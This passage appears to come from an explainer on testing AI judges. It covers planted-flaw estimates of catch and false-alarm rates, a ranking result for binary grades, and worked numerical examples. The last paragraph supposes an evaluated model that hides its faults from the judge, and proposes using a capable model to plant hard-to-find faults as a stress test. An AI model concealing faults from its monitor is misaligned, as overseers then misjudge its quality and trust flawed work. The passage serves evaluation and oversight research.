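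An organiser can also test an AI judge on tasks with checkable answers. The judge assesses mathematical arguments or programs without seeing the answer key or the tests, and its score is how often it was right, which doesn't depend on human opinion. But a judge that recognises a wrong proof may not recognise a misleading business report, so the test tasks should resemble the real ones as closely as possible.

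Planted flaws extend this to work that has no answer key. The organiser takes an output that seems sound, inserts a known fault and checks whether the judge finds it, as *RankJudge* did with conversations. This measures the judge's catch rate c, and outputs without planted faults give an estimate of its false-alarm rate f. If the judge then flags a share F of a model's ordinary outputs, the estimated share that is really faulty is

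p = (F − f) / (c − f)

Suppose the judge catches 70% of planted flaws and wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs. If it flags 5% of model A's outputs and 4% of model B's, the estimated fault rates are 4.4% and 2.9%.

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge can rank models correctly even when c and f are unknown. The model with more correct answers gets more passing marks if the judge only marks answers right or wrong, makes each kind of error at the same rate for every model, and is more likely to pass a correct answer than a wrong one. With three or more grades, this no longer holds, even with unlimited data.

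Suppose a judge grades answers as poor (1), fair (2) or good (3). Model X gets 15% poor and 85% fair, an average of 1.85. Model Y gets 45% poor, 30% fair and 25% good, an average of 1.80. X leads if the grades are correct. But if the judge marks half of all good answers as fair, then half of Y's answers were good and only 5% were fair. Y's true average is then 2.05, while X's is still 1.85. We can't tell from the grades alone which is the case. Where people can't check the work, asking an AI judge whether an answer contains a particular fault is therefore safer than asking it for a mark out of ten.

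Both the planted-flaw estimate and this result depend on the judge being equally good at finding every model's faults, which may not hold for the models that matter most. If model B hides its faults better and the judge catches only 40% of them, B's fault rate is 5.3% instead of 2.9%, and B is worse than A. Planting obvious mistakes in B's work would not reveal this. The organiser would need to plant flaws as hard to find as B's own, for instance by having a capable model try to hide faults from the judge.
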